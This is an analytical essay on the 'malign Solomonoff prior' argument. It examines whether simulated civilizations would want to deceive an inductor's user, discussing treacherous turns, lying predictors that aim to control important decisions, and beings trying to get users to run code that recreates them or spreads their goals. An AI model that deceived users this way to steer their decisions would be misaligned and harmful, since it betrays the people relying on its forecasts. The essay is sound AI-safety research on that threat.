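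Values that span universes can affect an inductor's user in the same way. A civilization that wants paperclips everywhere wants them in the user's universe too, even if the people there would rather have gardens.

The essay argues that someone's values can depend on a world other than the actual one because one world can contain facts about another, which it describes as "windows to other worlds". Somebody might run a detailed simulation of the other world, for example. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics is enough, because somewhere it will contain a specification of both worlds, or a good approximation. Someone who cares what happens in the Game of Life as a piece of mathematics, and not just on the screens in front of them, therefore has nosy values.

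A civilization that cares only about its own world can still have reason to care what happens in another, if it believes that events there affect its own. In the essay's example, a powerful being in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world, then creates or destroys puppies based on what it sees. People who believe this would have a reason to care what happens in the rainbow world, even if they care only about local puppies. But most civilizations inside the prior can't expect such a reward.

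The essay proposes to protect the AI's ability to learn through a bargain between the competing hypotheses about what humans want. Assuming that human values are not nosy would also protect it, but the essay rejects this assumption because human values may well be nosy. The essay suggests calling values that are not nosy "nice neighbors", but a commenter objects that such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

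## Whether it makes sense to care about other computable universes

A civilization might be confused to care about what happens in other universes. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth suspects that caring very much about influencing "the mathematical multiverse", the collection of all universes that mathematics can describe, may be "a philosophical mistake", but leaves the argument for another occasion. Philosophers have debated for decades whether it makes sense to care about other possible worlds, which is a closely related question, and some of their arguments apply here too.

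### Universes that may not exist

The most obvious reason to doubt that it makes sense to care about other computable universes is that they may not exist. A civilization can prove that a short program computes a universe in which someone consults an inductor, but the proof doesn't show that the universe exists. The success of Solomonoff induction doesn't show this either, since someone can trust the inductor's forecasts and still regard the programs behind them as just a tool for calculation.

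A civilization that is unsure can scale its concern by its confidence. If q is the probability that the target universe exists, the test becomes

q × w × p × D > the value lost at home by spending c

In the earlier example, a civilization that counted the target universe equally with its own (w = 1) had an expected gain of 0.005 and a loss of 0.000001. If it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the target universe exists (q = 0.01), the expected gain falls to 0.00005, which is still 50 times the loss. It would have a reason to act as long as q was above 1 in 5,000.

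An advanced civilization might become confident that other computable universes do not exist, but it would need a philosophical argument. Observation would not help much, because universes that never interact leave no traces in one another. Such an argument is hard to find partly because a very short program can run all other programs by alternating between them, a few steps at a time, so a single simple universe could contain every computable one. A sceptic can answer that this assumes program length is a guide to what is real, which is the point in dispute.

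Another reply replaces existence with caring weights, which are how much an agent cares about each universe. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant takes this approach in a 2014 post called "Preferences without Existence", signed Coscott. On this view, there is no fact about which universes are more real than others. Everyday choices can stay the same. People usually take an umbrella when clouds gather because they think rain is likely. Someone who used caring weights instead of probabilities would take it because they care more about simple worlds, where clouds keep bringing rain, than about complicated ones where the pattern stops today.

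In *Theories of Actuality*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1974) gives a reason to resist this. The joys and sorrows of a fictional character may move us, but Adams says we don't really believe it is bad that evils occur in a merely possible world, though they would be bad if they were actual. He thinks this reflects a belief that actual things have a special status of their own, so that Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ in more than how they are related to us. Adams is probably right about how most people think, and this counts against supposing that most people have preferences without existence. But it doesn't show that a civilization with such preferences would be contradicting itself.

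A civilization could influence the prediction of an inductor's user without being real, because the universal prior depends only on what each program would print. Adams quotes the philosopher David Lewis asking how we know that we don't live in an unactualized world ourselves. Lewis answered that "actual" works like "here", so anyone who calls their own world actual is right. A civilization in a program that nothing runs would likewise take itself to be real. If it cares only about what exists, its motive depends on whether it believes that the user exists too.

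### A total that nobody can change

Lewis held that every possible world exists and is as real as ours, a view called modal realism. If so, every evil that could happen does happen somewhere, and preventing one here seems to leave the total unchanged. Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing evils about, "since they will occur in some other possible world anyway", and doubted that Lewis's theory allowed an ethically satisfying answer.

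The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) raises the same difficulty for theories on which quantum events split reality into branches. Pruss argues that on these theories, preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit, and total reality is the same whatever we do. Consequences would then give us no reason to act, and ethics would retain at most its rules about the agent's own conduct, such as duties not to lie or kill.

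This is a serious problem for universe-spanning values. A civilization with such values may give the target universe a high caring weight, but if the total is fixed, D is zero for every decision the civilization could influence.

Max Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, discusses Mark Heller's example of this difficulty. Roz can easily save a drowning child, Righty, while Lisa, on a distant planet, can save another, Lefty. A pair of linked electrons, one in each woman's brain, guarantees that exactly one of them will decide to help, so one child will live and one will die whatever Roz does. Heller thinks that Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty, and that modal realism would put all of us in her position. Since we obviously should save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

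### Lewis's reply and local values

In the section "A Road to Indifference?" of *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) argues that we care about ourselves and those around us, not about the sum of good across all worlds. Cresswell illustrates this with a lottery. People who buy tickets know that someone will win, but they want to win it themselves.

Lewis extends the point to morality. He says that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils" and that our moral aims are "egocentric". Daniel Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis uses "egocentric" broadly, to include concern for one's family, country, or planet and its inhabitants. According to Lewis, only especially pure utilitarians have a problem, because they want to maximize total good wherever it occurs and whoever receives it. He adds that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough" and may already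 be too universalistic, because it betrays our particular affections.

If a civilization shares Lewis's attitude, it has every reason to prevent evils in its own universe. But it gives all other universes a caring weight of zero, so it has no reason to manipulate an inductor in one of them. If it instead cares about the total across all universes, Lewis's reply gives it no reason to act, because he agrees that the total is fixed. His reply therefore defends only locally bounded values. If there were no other reply, universe-spanning values would never give anyone a reason to act.

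Lewis's position is a moral view that people can reject. Cresswell finds it a strange claim about morality, and compares it to the common response to poverty abroad that we are responsible for our own, which many people accept and others don't. Nolan suspects that Lewis meant to condemn only moral systems devoted entirely to everyone's welfare, and would have allowed a system to have some universal elements. But Lewis also says that evils in other worlds should not seem relevant to morality even for a moment, so he would presumably have limited those elements to our own world.

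Cresswell has a different reply. In Lewis's theory, your counterpart is someone in another world who resembles you closely enough to represent what you might have done. Saying that your counterpart saves the child means only that you could have saved her, which is why you are to blame if you don't. This reply works as long as talk of other worlds is just a way of describing possibilities. Cresswell concedes that Heller would be right about the moral consequences if every possibility came true in some disconnected part of actual reality. A civilization that believes all computable universes exist believes something similar, so it needs a different reply.

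### What a weighted set of programs leaves to choose

Cresswell also quotes Lewis's remark that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because nothing about the system as a whole could have been otherwise. It might seem just as futile to want a program to print something different, since what each program prints is a mathematical fact.

A civilization's decision is one of the steps that produce its program's output, even though that output is a mathematical fact. Similarly, a chess program's move follows with certainty from its code and the position on the board, but the program would play worse without its search for good moves. Before deciding, the civilization doesn't know what its program will output. It can compare what all the programs it cares about would do under each possible decision, as Wei Dai's theory of preferences over programs recommends.

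Another universe may still contain the opposite decision, because a program could compute the same universe with an extra instruction that reverses what the civilization decides. If the two universes counted equally, their total value would be the same whatever the civilization decided.

Simplicity weights remove this balance. The extra instruction has to single out one decision from everything else that happens in the universe, so it makes the program longer. Suppose the instruction takes 20 bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of about a million, and the civilization must decide whether to secure a benefit worth 1. (These numbers are invented.)

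| The civilization's decision | Benefit in its own universe | Benefit in the variant | Total with equal weights | Total with simplicity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the benefit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Let it go | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Equal weights give the civilization no reason to prefer one option over another, but under simplicity weights, securing the benefit is about a million times better. Many other variants exist, but each needs its own instruction, and their combined weight should stay small as long as the decision is hard to single out.

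Heller's example changes in a similar way if the two children no longer count equally. Suppose Roz learned that there was only a one-in-a-million chance that Lefty and the distant planet existed. She would then clearly be obligated to save Righty, even though the electrons would still guarantee that Lisa, if she existed, did the opposite. A caring weight of one in a million has the same effect as that probability.

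*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) offers a solution that doesn't use weights. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Lewis would take both, because the choice cannot change whether the $1 million is there. Hill argues that a modal realist who accepts this reasoning should save the drowning child. Your choice has no causal effect on your counterpart, so saving the child adds one to the number saved whether or not your counterpart also saves a child.

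A manipulating civilization cannot use Hill's reply, because its influence on the target universe is logical rather than causal, and on Lewis's view of Newcomb's problem, an agent should ignore non-causal connections. The motive premise therefore requires the civilization to have both universe-spanning values and a decision theory that takes such connections into account.

### Infinite totals

If infinitely many universes contain happy lives and a civilization counts them all equally, it may be unable to compare its decisions. The total is infinite, and it stays infinite if the civilization adds or removes a billion happy lives. Counting only what a decision changes doesn't solve the problem if each program that computes the civilization's universe counts separately and equally. There are infinitely many such programs, because any program has endless longer versions that do the same thing.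 A single decision therefore changes infinitely many outcomes, and any two worthwhile projects may both appear infinitely good.

Simplicity weights avoid this when there is a limit to how good or bad a universe can be. Their sum is at most 1, and dividing each weight by that sum makes them add up to exactly 1. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the resulting weights, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the values of the universes. If every value lies between −B and B, then

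|w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …| ≤ (w₁ + w₂ + …) × B = B

The total is also finite and lies between −B and B whatever the civilization decides, so the civilization can compare the totals that would follow from different decisions.

Without a limit on the value of each universe, the weighted sum can be infinite. Suppose universes with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on contain 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Each universe contributes 1 to the sum, which is therefore infinite. Populations could even grow far faster than the weights shrink, because some short programs describe enormous numbers. A civilization that wants as many happy lives as possible, and values each additional life equally, places no such limit on a universe's value.

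The civilization could extend the discount to the contents of each universe by giving each life less weight the more bits it takes to single that life out. This keeps the total finite even if some universes are infinitely large, as long as there is a limit to how good or bad one life can be. But a life next to a conspicuous landmark then counts for more than an equally happy life in the middle of a crowd.

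If a civilization's weights add up to 1, it can't care equally about infinitely many universes. At most 1,000 universes can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more, so all but finitely many must count for very little. But the civilization could give the most weight to any universe it liked.

A civilization could care more about simpler universes, but how simple a universe is depends on the choice of universal machine. If each of two machines needs 100 extra bits to simulate the other, the weights they give to the same universe can differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. An inductor can recover from a poor choice of machine because data gradually correct its predictions, but data can't correct the civilization's weights, since they measure how much it cares about each universe.

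Many people would also object on moral grounds to weighting universes by their simplicity. Someone in a universe with a long program can suffer just as much as someone in a universe with a short one, and it is hard to explain to the first person why their suffering matters less. This is a strong reason to doubt that simplicity weights are right, but weights can be arbitrary without being incoherent. Most parents care more about their own children than about a stranger's, and they act on this without a formula for how much more.

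### Correct values and held values

A civilization can coherently care about other universes if it weights them by simplicity, limits how much any one universe can matter, and recognizes logical connections between its decisions and events elsewhere. So none of these objections shows that such caring is incoherent in a way that leaves it with no practical consequences. If one did, no civilization could act on it, and Wyeth's suspicion would refute the motive premise.

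Whether anyone ought to have such values is a separate question. The motive premise is that some civilizations want to influence decisions in target universes, and they can want this without being right to. If a civilization gets the user of an inductor to run a program that turns everything into paperclips, the user's universe fills up with paperclips whether or not paperclips in other universes are worth caring about.

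Mark Xu, who has thought about this question, counts happy lives in other universes as a priority, though a low one. Xu could be mistaken about whether those lives should matter to us, but Xu's view is still some evidence that intelligent beings can come to care about them.

If advanced civilizations tended to discover and adopt the correct values, a good argument for or against caring about other computable universes would be evidence about how many civilizations care about them. But if civilizations can understand such arguments and still keep their original goals, as people usually imagine a paperclip maximizer doing, then even a conclusive argument on Wyeth's side would not make an inductor any safer to use.

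## Values tied to oneself or to one's own universe

Most of what people want concerns themselves, the people they know, or the part of the world they live in. If other civilizations are similar, many of them have indexical values, which refer to the valuer, or locally bounded values, which count only what happens in a limited region. Neither kind ordinarily gives a reason to manipulate an inductor in another universe. A civilization with such values could still have a reason if it is unsure which universe it is in, regards a copy in another universe as itself, or acts for someone who gives it something in return.

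### What makes a value indexical

In *The problem of the essential indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and he eventually realized that he was that shopper. In *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Ted Sider points out that some belief of Perry's must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and he argues that no description can replace "I" in such a belief.

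The philosopher David Lewis gave a more extreme example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis concluded that the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Turner (2009) explains in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that this account also covers desires. Someone who wants to survive wants to have the property of surviving, which one person can have and another in the same world can lack.

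Let W be a complete description of everything that happens in every universe, let i be the holder of a value, and let u(W, i) be how well W satisfies that value.

- A value is **indexical** if replacing i with a different holder can change u while W stays the same.
- A value is **locally bounded** if there is a region R such that nothing outside R ever changes u.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction between agent-neutral moral theories, which give everyone the same aims, and agent-relative ones, which give different people different aims, such as the welfare of their own children.

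"Happiness within this universe" is locally bounded, since it excludes happiness in other universes, but it is impartial because everyone in the same universe who holds it has the same aim. "Copies of me anywhere" is indexical, since you and I would want copies of different people, but it isn't locally bounded.

| | Counts only the holder's own universe | Counts other universes too |
|---|---|---|
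| **Impartial** | Happiness within this universe | Happiness anywhere |
| **Indexical** | My survival in this body | Copies of me anywhere |

The phrase "this universe" complicates the first definition because it refers to whichever universe the speaker is in, like "actual" in Lewis's *Anselm and actuality* (1970). Two civilizations in different universes could both say they want happiness within this universe, yet have different aims. The simplest approach is to treat this dependence on the speaker's universe as a matter of scope, and to reserve "indexical" for values that refer to their holder in some further way.

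A locally bounded value can concern a universe other than the holder's own. For example, a civilization could care only about a particular universe that it considers especially beautiful. If someone in that universe used an inductor, the civilization might have a strong reason to interfere.

### Why the plain forms give no reason to act

A civilization that wants happiness only within its own universe gives every other universe a caring weight of zero, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating inductors there.

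If a civilization wants only to survive in its present bodies, D, the size of the improvement, is zero, because a user's decisions don't affect those bodies. This is true even if the civilization has no rule against counting events elsewhere.

The first civilization would need to care more widely, or to believe that the user's decision affects its own universe. The second might act differently if it changed its mind about what counts as survival, even if it remained completely selfish.

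### A civilization that does not know where it is

In a story Paul Christiano told in the 2021 exchange with Michael Cohen, a civilization learns that a 22-state Turing machine may describe its physics and suspects that it exists inside someone's reasoning about the universal prior. Christiano did not think the story was particularly realistic, but told it to make his earlier argument easier to picture.

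Its members can't be certain, because other simple structures could produce the same physics. But they have long debated the possibility, and the discovery makes it harder to ignore. Although they care a great deal about their own world, they decide to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on escape.

They look for output channels that have not yet printed anything, such as those that respond only to events that never occur naturally. They also build vast numbers of cameras, in case a program reads its output from one, and they keep doing this indefinitely.

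Escape here means influencing a user's decisions, not physically leaving. When Cohen pressed Christiano about motives, Christiano said he imagined a civilization that cares about something like human flourishing and wants more of it in the user's universe. Because this value spans universes, such a civilization would have a reason to act even if it knew exactly where it was.

For a selfish civilization, its location matters much more. Like Lewis's gods, it could know every fact about every program and still not know whether it is the civilization in a universe of its own or an identical one on a computer in the user's universe. Let r be the probability that it is on the user's computer, p its chance of influencing the user, and G how much better off the user's decision would then make it. Acting pays if

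r × p × G > the value lost at home

With the figures from the earlier example (p = 0.01, a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.000001), the civilization has a reason to act if r is above 1 in 5,000, the same threshold as for the caring weight. A selfish civilization that is unsure of its own location can therefore have as strong a motive as one that cares about another universe.

The probability that the civilization should assign to being on someone's computer is much harder to settle. It could weight possible locations by program length, as a Solomonoff inductor weights explanations. A program that computes the user's universe and then picks out one computer in it is probably much longer than a 22-state machine. If it is 13 bits longer, the location on the computer gets about 1/8,000 of the independent universe's weight, which is below the threshold. Many such computers could raise the total. Christiano's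 civilization takes its simple physics as evidence that it is on someone's computer, because it sees no reason why a Turing machine would matter to anyone except a computer scientist.

#### Survival as a reason for accuracy

Suppose a user runs many programs and stops each one when it makes a wrong prediction. A civilization that believes it is in one of these programs can infer that the program's output has been correct so far. Cohen argues that its inhabitants would then be wise not to interfere with the output, and that a treacherous turn would be suicide. He expects far more of them to support keeping their world running than ending it for a chance to change another.

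Cohen later estimated that the decision to make a treacherous turn adds 5 bits to the description of a manipulating civilization, a factor of 2^5 = 32. He guessed, in effect, that 31 out of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so to survive. His range was 1 to 12 bits, which puts the share that would turn treacherous between a half and about 1 in 4,000.

If Cohen is right, most of these civilizations help the user. A civilization with no interest in inductors almost certainly won't match the user's data, so the inductor will eliminate its program. A civilization trying to survive will keep matching the data, even when another civilization begins to lie. If all 32 civilizations have equal weight on the user's data, the liar controls only about 3 percent of their combined prediction.

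But the liar may concentrate its effort more. It has reason to copy only the data behind important decisions, while a civilization that fears being switched off has reason to copy any data that someone may be checking it against. Suppose that one decision in a thousand is important, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses. If the 31 survivors spread their effort over all thousand and the liar concentrates on the important one, it has about 32 times their combined weight there, and so controls about 97 percent of the joint prediction. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because people who go to the trouble of running such programs are more likely to be making important decisions.

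Wanting to survive also gives the civilization no reason to be accurate when the user is about to finish. Suppose that staying in use is worth 1 to the civilization and that a lie has a 1 percent chance of working. Lying is then worthwhile only if success is worth more than 100. But if the user will switch off the computer after the next answer regardless, an accurate answer gains the civilization nothing, so lying is worthwhile even for a small gain. The people outside the sealed room in the earlier example want only one answer, so they could easily be in this position.

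#### Christiano's objection

Christiano thinks that a civilization that expects to stop existing after a wrong prediction is mistaken about metaphysics. The users he has in mind reason about the civilization without running its program, so they have nothing to switch off. He also points out that the same civilization exists in infinitely many programs with different outputs, so it doesn't need to protect any single one. Cohen thought the issue was tangential and did not answer it.

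Christiano is probably right about an ideal inductor, since a program computes the same thing whether or not the user trusts it. But this means the user can neither end the civilization nor rescue it, so a selfish civilization that accepts the objection loses its reason to predict accurately as well as its reason to lie. Cohen's 31 survivors would mostly drop out of the calculation, unless they also cared about something in the user's universe.

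His estimate could still apply to civilizations that make the mistake Christiano has in mind. But I doubt many of them could manipulate an inductor, since they would need to reconstruct another universe's data while misunderstanding their own relation to its inhabitants.

Christiano also describes an intermediate case in which the user simulates the early history of various civilizations to find out whether they commit themselves to manipulating the prior. A civilization that could be in one of these simulations has an ordinary causal way to influence the user, because the user observes what it does. This makes the influence easier to understand, but a selfish civilization still has to benefit from it. If the user is looking for manipulators to avoid them, the civilization may do better to appear harmless.

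### Whether a copy counts as oneself

A selfish civilization could also gain from a decision in another universe if the user there built a copy of it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions beings that get us to write them into existence. Whether being copied is a selfish gain depends on what makes someone the same person.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that records the exact state of a person's body and then destroys the body. Another machine on Mars uses the record to build a replica, which has all of the person's memories. In a second version, the original stays alive and can talk to the replica. Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as continuity of memories, intentions and character, whatever its cause.

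Even Parfit's generous view doesn't clearly cover a replica in another universe. In his teletransporter example, a radio signal carries the information from the original to the replica on Mars. If an inductor's user reasons abstractly about a civilization and then builds a copy of it, nothing travels between the universes. Someone who requires a causal connection could therefore deny that the copy is a continuation of anyone.

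| What the civilization counts as itself | Does a copy in the user's universe count? |
|---|---|
| These particular bodies | No |
| Anyone whose memories and character were caused by its own | Only if there is a causal connection, for instance because the civilization is already running on the user's computer |
| Anyone with the same memories and character | Yes |

A civilization that takes the last view can want to influence the user for entirely selfish reasons. Cohen considers one that wants its output to make people run code that recreates the civilization. He thinks its control over that output would be extremely limited and imprecise, which casts doubt on whether it could succeed, but it would still have a motive to try.

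The strength of the motive also depends on the civilization's prospects at home. If it wants at least one copy of itself to survive, a copy elsewhere is only insurance while it is safe. The motive is strongest near the end, when its universe can no longer support life, because a copy elsewhere may then be its only chance to continue and its remaining resources will have few other uses. A selfish civilization that has ignored inductors for most of its history could therefore become interested in them at that point. It would still have to consider how a user might treat a copy created through deception.

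If all computable universes exist, then in at least one of them an exact copy of the civilization finds a safe place to live and survives for an arbitrarily long time. A civilization that wants only for such a copy to survive somewhere will therefore get what it wants whatever it does, and D is zero for every decision a user might make.

A civilization that cares only about itself must want more copies of itself, or want its copies to live in universes with more weight, to have a reason to act. Such a civilization resembles a paperclip maximizer that wants paperclips to exist anywhere, but it wants copies of itself instead of paperclips. Its value is indexical because it refers to the civilization, but it applies as widely as an impartial value that counts happiness everywhere.

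### Acting for payment

A civilization that doesn't care about a target universe may still act there on behalf of someone who does. In the simplest case, two civilizations in the same universe trade. Suppose one controls the part of that universe that makes the best output channel, and the other wants people everywhere to be happy. The second can pay the first in matter or energy to send a message. Both can inspect the equipment, and the buyer can withhold payment until the equipment is ready. A seller that cares only about itself or its own universe therefore has a reason to take part in the manipulation.

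Trade between parties who never meet also requires the civilization's trading partner to deliver something inside the region that the civilization's values cover. If the civilization cares about the whole of its own universe, a distant partner in that universe could create what the civilization values in galaxies the civilization will never see. If it cares only about its own light cone, anything the partner creates beyond that light cone is worthless to it. In discussing the implications of cooperation with distant agents, Finnveden therefore assumes that the participants care about what happens outside their light cones.

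The trading partner's decision also has to depend on the civilization's. It might if the two reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. That choice must be evidence about agents with different values, not only about agents who already want the same things. Finnveden tentatively guesses that his own decisions are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. But he is comparing groups of humans who accept similar arguments, and he expects this kind of cooperation to give humans less reason to help aliens than to help each other.

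The weaker the connection between the civilization's decision and its compensation, the larger the compensation must be. Suppose that manipulation loses the civilization 0.000001 in value, as before, and that deciding to act raises the probability of compensation by 10 percentage points. The compensation must then be worth more than 0.00001, or ten times the loss, to give the civilization a reason to act.

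Someone in another universe could also reward the civilization if they can influence an inductor in its universe. Two civilizations with purely local values might help each other this way, each sending useful predictions to inductors in the other's universe, perhaps without deceiving anyone. Each would benefit only from what happened in its own universe. But each civilization's universe would need to have a short program under the version of the prior used in the other, and each civilization would have to identify the other's data. They would also need good reason to expect cooperation from a partner they could never contact.

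In every such arrangement, someone, possibly an inhabitant of the target universe, has to care about what happens there. Compensation can give a motive to civilizations that would otherwise have none, but it can't create the original demand.

### Which values stay inert

A wish for happiness within one's own universe gives a civilization no reason to manipulate inductors in other universes as long as it is confident that it isn't running on the user's computer and nobody offers it a suitable reward for the manipulation. The same is true of wishes to survive in one's present bodies and to have descendants by birth, since a user in another universe can't satisfy either one.

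Other indexical values give a civilization reason to manipulate inductors from the start. A civilization that wants as many copies of itself as possible can gain from a user's decision, and so can one that wants people in every universe to know its name or obey its laws. Such a civilization may not care about anyone else's welfare, but it still has a reason to manipulate inductors if it expects to gain more than it gives up. The wish to survive has less predictable effects. If a civilization believes it is running on the user's computer, this wish can make it the most reliable forecaster available until the user no longer needs its forecasts.

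## Values that can be satisfied

Values are satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy them fully or almost fully. For example, a civilization that wants a billion happy lives can stop once it has them, while one that wants as many happy lives as possible always has a use for more matter and energy.

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, calls such values "resource-satiable". He contrasts them with hedonistic utilitarianism, under which an extra happy mind adds as much value to a world with 10 billion happy minds as to a world with 10. Many personal wishes look satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. But a civilization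 whose people are easily contented still has insatiable values if it wants as many contented people as possible to exist.

A civilization that already has what it wants may still have reason to manipulate an inductor in another universe, depending on which universes the limit on its values covers.

### Where the cap applies

Let x₀ be the amount of something good, such as happy lives, in the civilization's own universe. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts in other universes, and w₁, w₂ and so on the caring weights of those universes. Let f be a function that rises with the amount and then levels off.

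| Form of satiability | Total value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at home, no other concern | f(x₀) | A billion happy lives here, and nothing else matters |
| Cap in each universe | f(x₀) + w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … | A billion happy lives in every universe |
| Cap on the total | f(x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) | Each extra happy life counts for less, the more there are in all universes together |

Among values that can be satisfied, only those concerned solely with the civilization's own universe reliably remove the motive to manipulate an inductor. This is mainly because a civilization with such values gives other universes no weight, so it would have nothing to gain there even if its values could never be satisfied.

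A civilization whose values can be satisfied is harder to recruit with offers of matter or energy, because these are worth nothing to it once it has all it wants at home. It could still have a reason to manipulate the inductor if it suspected that its home was running on the user's computer and that the user might switch it off.

### When home is full

Many civilizations might combine a cap at home with a faint concern for what happens elsewhere. Suppose that a civilization controls its whole universe, and that its values there are complete once it has used a tenth of the resources. Spending a millionth of the universe on an inductor lost the linear civilization in the earlier example 0.000001 in value, so it needed a caring weight above 1 in 5,000. The satiable civilization can take the same millionth from the nine-tenths it has no use for. It loses nothing, and the test becomes

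w × p × D > 0

Any positive caring weight is enough, as long as the attempt has some chance of making an improvement. With p = 0.01 and D = 0.5 as before, a weight of one in a trillion gives an expected gain of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still more than zero. A linear civilization with a weight of 1 in 10,000 has no reason to act, even though it cares 100 million times as much about the target universe.

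The satiable civilization is more reluctant to spend resources while it is still short of them. If it controls 5 percent of its universe, it has half of what it needs, and each unit is worth ten times as much to it as to the linear civilization. The table also includes a civilization that is never quite satisfied, because each additional tenth of the universe is worth half as much as the previous tenth.

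| Values at home | Share of the universe it controls | Value lost by spending a millionth of the universe | Caring weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.000001 | Above 1 in 5,000 |
| Complete at a tenth | 5 percent | 0.00001 | Above 1 in 500 |
| Each further tenth worth half as much | All | About 0.00000001 | Above about 1 in 500,000 |
| Complete at a tenth | All | 0 | Anything above 0 |

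A young civilization could therefore have good reasons to ignore inductors, then become interested in them once it is rich, even if its values stay the same.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same effect in a different setting. They imagine a social planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animal welfare. In a poor economy, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, she eventually discourages it, which a planner who did not care about animals at all would never do. In a sufficiently rich economy, it hardly matters how much she cares about animals, provided that she cares "at least a tiny little bit". They conclude that in a very rich world it is more important to keep altruism from being zero than to raise its average level. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity" and recommend it because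 it would let many neglected values be met with few resources. The same slight generosity is enough to motivate a civilization inside the Solomonoff prior to interfere with predictions made in another universe.

However, acting may still slightly set back a satisfied civilization's own goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any agent with goals for the future has a reason to protect itself, so the civilization could use its spare resources for defences and reserves. If diverting a millionth of the universe raised its risk of losing everything by one in a trillion, it would need a caring weight above 1 in 5 billion, which is still a very low threshold.

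A civilization would also have a use for its spare resources in its own universe if it had even a weak desire that could never be fully satisfied. For example, it might have all the happy lives it wants but still slightly value each additional sculpture, or want its people to live for as long as the energy lasts. It would then have to weigh that desire against its concern for the target universe. If both are weak, either one could be stronger.

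### A cap in each universe

Bostrom's *Hail Mary* paper gives a clear example of a cap that applies separately in many places. He wants a fallback for designers who cannot work out how to give an AI human values. They might instead give it a goal that distant AIs could help satisfy using few resources, so that those AIs would have something to offer it in a trade without contact. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in each Hubble volume, a region roughly as large as the part of the universe we can observe. The cookie is a small object, such as a particular one-megabyte file.

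The AI needs only one cookie in its own region, so it soon runs out of useful things to do there, and everything it still wants is in other regions. Bostrom describes this as having "resource-satiable goals that it cannot satisfy itself". His regions could all lie in one physical universe, but a civilization that wanted a cookie in every computable universe would be in the same position. It would have almost all of its own universe's resources to spare, and the user of an inductor in another universe could make the cookie it wants there.

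This kind of cap also affects which users a civilization would target. Suppose a civilization wants every universe to contain a billion happy lives, counts all universes equally, and already has a billion in its own. Without its intervention, one user's universe will have no happy lives, a second user's will have 900 million, and a third user's will have 2 billion. If the value of each universe rises linearly from 0 at no happy lives to 1 at a billion, then stays there, D is 1 for the first universe, 0.1 for the second, and 0 for the third. An insatiable civilization could want to add lives to all three.

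The civilization would also ask for less. A paperclip maximizer could use all of the user's matter, but a civilization that wants one cookie needs only a little storage space. Bostrom calls such values "porous" because, like a sponge, they take up a large volume but leave plenty of room in it for other values. Values capped in each universe can therefore give a civilization a strong motive to interfere and still leave the user with nearly everything, unless the cap is high.

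How the civilization adds up its successes matters if it has other uses for its resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make paperclips at home and to increase the fraction of all Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. If only one Hubble volume in 10^200 contains an AI able to make a cookie, trade can change that fraction by at most 10^−200, and the AI's interest in paperclips overwhelms its interest in cookies. A civilization that is fully satisfied at home would have no such competing interest, so even this tiny improvement would matter to it.

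An insatiable goal at home does not always crowd out the wider one, though. Bostrom also suggests a formula that multiplies the two:

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂)

(The formula leaves out a very small extra term.) Let U₁ be the number of galaxies that an AI has turned into paperclips and U₂ the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and let γ be 0.1. If U₂ rises from 0 to 0.01, U rises by 0.1 percent. The AI would therefore give up as much as 0.1 percent of its galaxies to bring this about, so an AI with more galaxies would give up more of them. An AI with 10^11 galaxies would give up as many as 10^8. (Bostrom gives 10^9, ten times what the formula implies.)

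### A cap on the total

If the cap applies to the total over all universes, a civilization can be almost satisfied everywhere at once. It would then hardly care about one more user's decision, but it would care just as little about the resources it has to spend.

Let T be the weighted total before the civilization acts, so that its overall value is V = f(T). The attempt reduces the total by c at home. With probability p, it also increases the total by w × D. If these changes are small compared with T, the expected change in V is approximately

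f′(T) × (w × p × D − c)

Here f′(T) is the slope of f at T, or how much V rises for each unit added to the total. If the slope is positive, the result is positive exactly when w × p × D is greater than c, which is the same condition as in the linear case.

In the earlier example with w = 1, the expected gain was 0.005 and the loss was 0.000001. If the civilization is so nearly satisfied that the slope is one in a billion, both shrink by a factor of a billion, and the gain is still 5,000 times the loss.

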